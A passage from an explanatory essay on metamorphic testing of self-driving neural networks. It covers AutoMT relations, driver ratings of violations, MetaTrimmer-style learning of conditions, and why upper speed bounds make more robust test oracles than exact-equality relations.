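Both relations lack a condition on the car's speed, and the "Given" part records only the road type. Liang and colleagues reply that the matching step supplies the condition, since it selects only cars that are above the limit or already moving. This design is reasonable, but it makes an essential part of the relation depend on a language model's output in each test. In an automatic check of whether the parts of a relation fit together and suit the scene, 89.8 per cent of the German tests and 98.3 per cent of the Californian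 ones passed, compared with all of the expert-written relations.

The high endorsement figures also do not establish that the relations are true. "Slow down at a 50 km/h sign" resembles the traffic rule it came from, and an expert could reasonably endorse it as a summary of the law without considering every speed at which a car might approach the sign.

### What drivers thought of the violations

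Liang and colleagues used the relations to test six driving networks that output speed and steering. For "slow down", the new speed had to fall below a bound based on how much the networks' predictions varied. The bound avoids counting tiny reductions as slowing down, but it ties the required drop to disagreement between the networks instead of stopping distance.

Fifteen licensed drivers then watched 118 randomly chosen pairs of original and altered videos and judged whether the car's predicted motion was reasonable.

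| | Drivers found the motion reasonable | Drivers found it unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation satisfied** | 36.9% | 19.0% |
| **Relation broken** | 14.8% | 29.3% |

The relations' verdicts matched the drivers' in 66.2 per cent of cases. With the same proportions of verdicts, chance alone would have produced a match in about 50 per cent. The relations therefore carry some information about what people consider unsafe, but not much. If the drivers' verdicts are taken as correct, 14.8 per cent of all cases were false alarms, which is about a third of the alarms, and 19 per cent were missed faults, which is about two-fifths of the cases that drivers objected to.

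However, the drivers' view is an uncertain standard. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters in the earlier study of RMT also disagreed widely.

Liang and colleagues describe one missed fault. *AutoMT* added a red light, and the car slowed down as the relation required, but drivers expected it to stop. They explain that networks of this kind rarely output a speed of zero because of biases in the training data. A ceiling on speed would make a better test here too. If the stop line is 30 metres away on a dry road, a car can be going at most 14.6 metres per second if it is to stop in time. A car that slows from 20 to 18 metres per second satisfies "slow down" but would cross the line.

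In one of the false alarms, *AutoMT* made the weather snowy and a network kept its speed. The relation required the network to slow down, but the drivers thought conditions were safe enough to continue.

Liang and colleagues attribute this to differing driving habits and argue that a car should in principle slow down in snow. They may be right. The drivers were watching a video and couldn't feel how slippery the road was, and experiments on fog suggest that people can misjudge speed from pictures. Snow also reduces grip more than rain does.

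Alternatively, the relation may have been false in this scene. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, which is plausible for packed snow, and 100 metres of view, the stopping rule allows about 17.9 metres per second (65 km/h). A car travelling at 10 metres per second could keep its speed, but one travelling at 25 would have to slow down. The relation includes neither the car's speed nor its view, so it can't be used to tell which case this was.

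### Learning where a relation holds

A tester can look for conditions in test logs, as in the earlier calculator example, instead of writing them in advance. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, MetaTrimmer, which generates random inputs, applies a set of relations to them, and logs which relations break. MetaTrimmer treats a relation that never breaks as applying to the program, and one that always breaks as not applying. If a relation breaks for only some inputs, a person studies the log to find out which inputs those are.

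Suppose a program calculates the average of a list, and a relation requires the average to rise when every number is multiplied by 3. The relation holds exactly when the numbers add up to more than zero. For the list 3, 2, 18, 0, 16, the average rises from 7.8 to 23.4, but for −1, −2, −5, it falls from about −2.7 to −8. A tester who saw only these two lists might restrict the relation to lists without negative numbers. That would needlessly exclude lists such as −5, −1, 14, 1, whose average rises from 2.25 to 6.75.

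Duque Torres (2025), in *Classifying, Constraining and Ranking Metamorphic Relations*, automated part of the search with MetaTrimmer+. It describes each list by features such as whether it contains a zero, whether it has more negative numbers than positive ones, and whether its sum is negative, then looks for features that tend to occur with violations. In a program that adds up a list, only half of the lists with more negative numbers than positive ones violated the multiplication relation, but every list with a negative sum did.

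Duque Torres tried six relations on 44 small Python programs and found 36 combinations in which a relation held for some inputs and broke for others. The method produced useful conditions for 68 per cent of these combinations, but for the rest its rules were unclear or contradicted each other. For one statistical program, the rules linked violations to lists where positive numbers outweighed negative ones, lists where negative numbers outweighed positive ones, and lists where the two balanced.

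The method can find a condition only if somebody has recorded the right feature. It found nothing helpful for relations that add or remove a number, because its features described the original list, not the changed one. A driving log that records only "rain" would have the same limitation. It would need to include the car's speed, the sight distance and the grip for a search to discover that speed must fall when v is greater than v_safe.

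The range of the data also matters. With whole numbers from 1 to 50, the multiplication relation held for every list the summing program received. With numbers from −15 to 15, it held for only 46 per cent of the lists. A tester who tried only the positive numbers would have seen no need for a condition. Similarly, a tester who had only logs of slow city driving might conclude that speed never has to change in rain.

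### Conditions learned from a faulty program

Learning conditions in this way is much riskier for a driving model, which may itself be wrong.

If a model ignores rain completely, it violates the relation requiring it to slow below the safe speed in every scene where slowing is needed. Under MetaTrimmer's rule, a relation that is always violated does not apply to the program, so the tester would discard the one test that had revealed the fault.

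A partial fault is harder to spot. For example, a model might be tested on 30 wet scenes in which the car must slow down, 20 by day and 10 at night, and slow correctly in all the daytime scenes but none of the night ones. A search of the log would show a violation in every night scene, and might propose the condition "by day". The model would then never violate the refined relation, although it drives too fast on wet roads at night.

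In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres and colleagues suggest turning consistent violations of a relation into negative tests, which require later versions of the program to break the relation again. This makes sense if the relation was wrong. But if the model was wrong, a later version repaired to slow correctly at night would fail the negative test.

As a safeguard, they have a tester first look for obvious faults and repeat the process until none remain. This would probably catch a model that ignores rain everywhere, but it depends on the tester recognising a fault without help from the relation, which is difficult for driving.

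Other methods for learning relations have the same weakness. Ayerdi and colleagues warn that *GenMorph* learns what a program does, which may differ from what its makers intended, so a person may need to check the results. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) had to address this problem because it deals with programs known to be faulty. Several existing techniques assumed a correct program, whereas its method learns from test cases that the faulty program passes. The equivalent for driving would be to learn only from drives that somebody has already judged good, which would bring back some of the work that metamorphic testing was supposed to save.

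Learned conditions are still useful as suggestions. A tester can accept one if physics, the law or good driving practice explains it. For example, a tester could accept "speed needn't fall if the car can already stop within its view" but not "speed needn't fall at night". Learned conditions can also be used to check whether an update changed the model's behaviour, since that check doesn't require the old behaviour to have been right.

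### Who has to know the context

A conditional test is only as reliable as the information used to check its condition. DeVries and Fredericks acknowledge that their relations can't cover anything the drone's sensors fail to detect. A monitor in a moving car has the same problem, since the fog that hides a pedestrian may also make visibility hard to measure.

A tester can determine the driving conditions more easily before release, because the tester created the follow-up case. The tester chooses the visibility when adding fog with the standard formula, and can set the grip and read the distance to every obstacle in a simulator. The car's own sensors don't need to supply this information. Recorded video is more limited, because the log may include the original speed but usually doesn't include the state of the road.

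*AutoMT* fills such gaps with a vision-language model, which will sometimes be wrong but can still be much better than a fixed rule. Suppose that a car needs to slow down in 300 of 1,000 rain scenes, and that the vision-language model misjudges a tenth of those 300 and a tenth of the other 700. A correct driver, who slows only where necessary, would then get up to 70 false alarms, and a driving model that ignores rain would pass in 30 of the 300 scenes where it should slow down. A rule that always requires slowing down would give the correct driver 700 false alarms, while a rule that always requires the same speed would miss the error in all 300 scenes.

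The calculation is too optimistic if the scene reader and the driving model make the same mistakes. Both may miss thin fog at night, and the test would then pass in the scenes where it is most needed. A tester can reduce this risk by taking the context from how the follow-up case was made, or from other sensors, instead of running a second model on the same image.

### Fewer tests for each relation

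Every condition also removes scenes from the test. Zhu and colleagues list finding good relations and finding inputs that meet their conditions as the two main difficulties of metamorphic testing. If 40 per cent of recorded scenes show a free road, and the car is above the new safe speed in 10 per cent of those, only 40 of 1,000 recordings can be used to test a relation with both conditions.

Some of this loss is useful, because most of the other 960 scenes couldn't have shown whether the model slows when it must and would only have made the test look bigger. The conditional speed rule also loses fewer scenes than calculated, because its second line still applies when the car is already slow enough.

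In a simulator, testers can also create the scenes they need, for example by starting the car at 25 metres per second and then adding rain. For recorded drives, they can keep several relations with different conditions. DeVries and Fredericks suggest joining all the conditions with "or" to see which situations at least one relation covers. If none covers wet roads at night, the tester knows to write one.

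In *AutoMT*, poor images invalidated more tests than unsuitable relations did. Of its tests, 40.7 per cent of the German ones and 47.9 per cent of the Californian ones were valid. The rest were invalid mainly because the intended change didn't show up properly in the image. With nine expert-written relations instead, 50.4 and 38.8 per cent were valid, and the main cause of failure was the same. Better image generators should therefore make many of the invalid tests valid without any change to the conditions.

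### How much a tester needs to specify

The most serious objection is that there is always another condition to add. A rule for rain has to account for grip and sight distance, then the gap to the car in front, then parked vans, glare, standing water and local speed limits. A tester who lists everything that affects the right speed has written the full specification that metamorphic testing was meant to avoid. Yousefizadeh and colleagues call it "generally infeasible" to encode every nuance of safe behaviour in fixed rules.

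To require exactly the same speed before and after a change, the tester has to rule out every good reason for the speed to differ, which is a strong objection to conditions that aim to restore equality. Each factor they forget can cause false alarms. For example, if they forget parked vans, the test flags a car that slows down for one.

A tester needs to know much less to set an upper limit. Suppose stopping distance allows 20 metres per second, the speed limit allows 22 and a parked van allows 11. The car must stay below all three, so the limit is 11. A tester who forgets the van will use 20. The test then misses a car that passes the van at 15, but it doesn't flag any correct driver. Adding the van later makes the test stricter, and the old limit is still correct as an upper limit.

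The tester doesn't need exact values either. On the free wet road with 70.5 metres of view, the earlier values gave a limit of 19.9 metres per second. If the tester is unsure about the grip and the car's reaction time, they can choose values that favour the car, such as a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a reaction time of half a second, which raise the limit to about 24.0 metres per second. A model that stays at 25 metres per second still fails, so the tester doesn't need to know the ideal speed. The generous limit will miss a model that drives at 22 metres per second on a road with poor grip, but this may be acceptable if it keeps false alarms low.

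A lower limit on speed is harder to justify than an upper one. The conditional rule passes a car that slows from 25 metres per second to 3 in light drizzle, which a tester might want to flag as needless. But a single good reason, such as a child near the kerb or a lorry braking ahead, is enough to make the low speed correct. A tester can call a speed too high by knowing one reason to go slower, but to call it too low they need to know that no such reason exists. They can realistically know this on an empty simulated road, but seldom in a recorded street.
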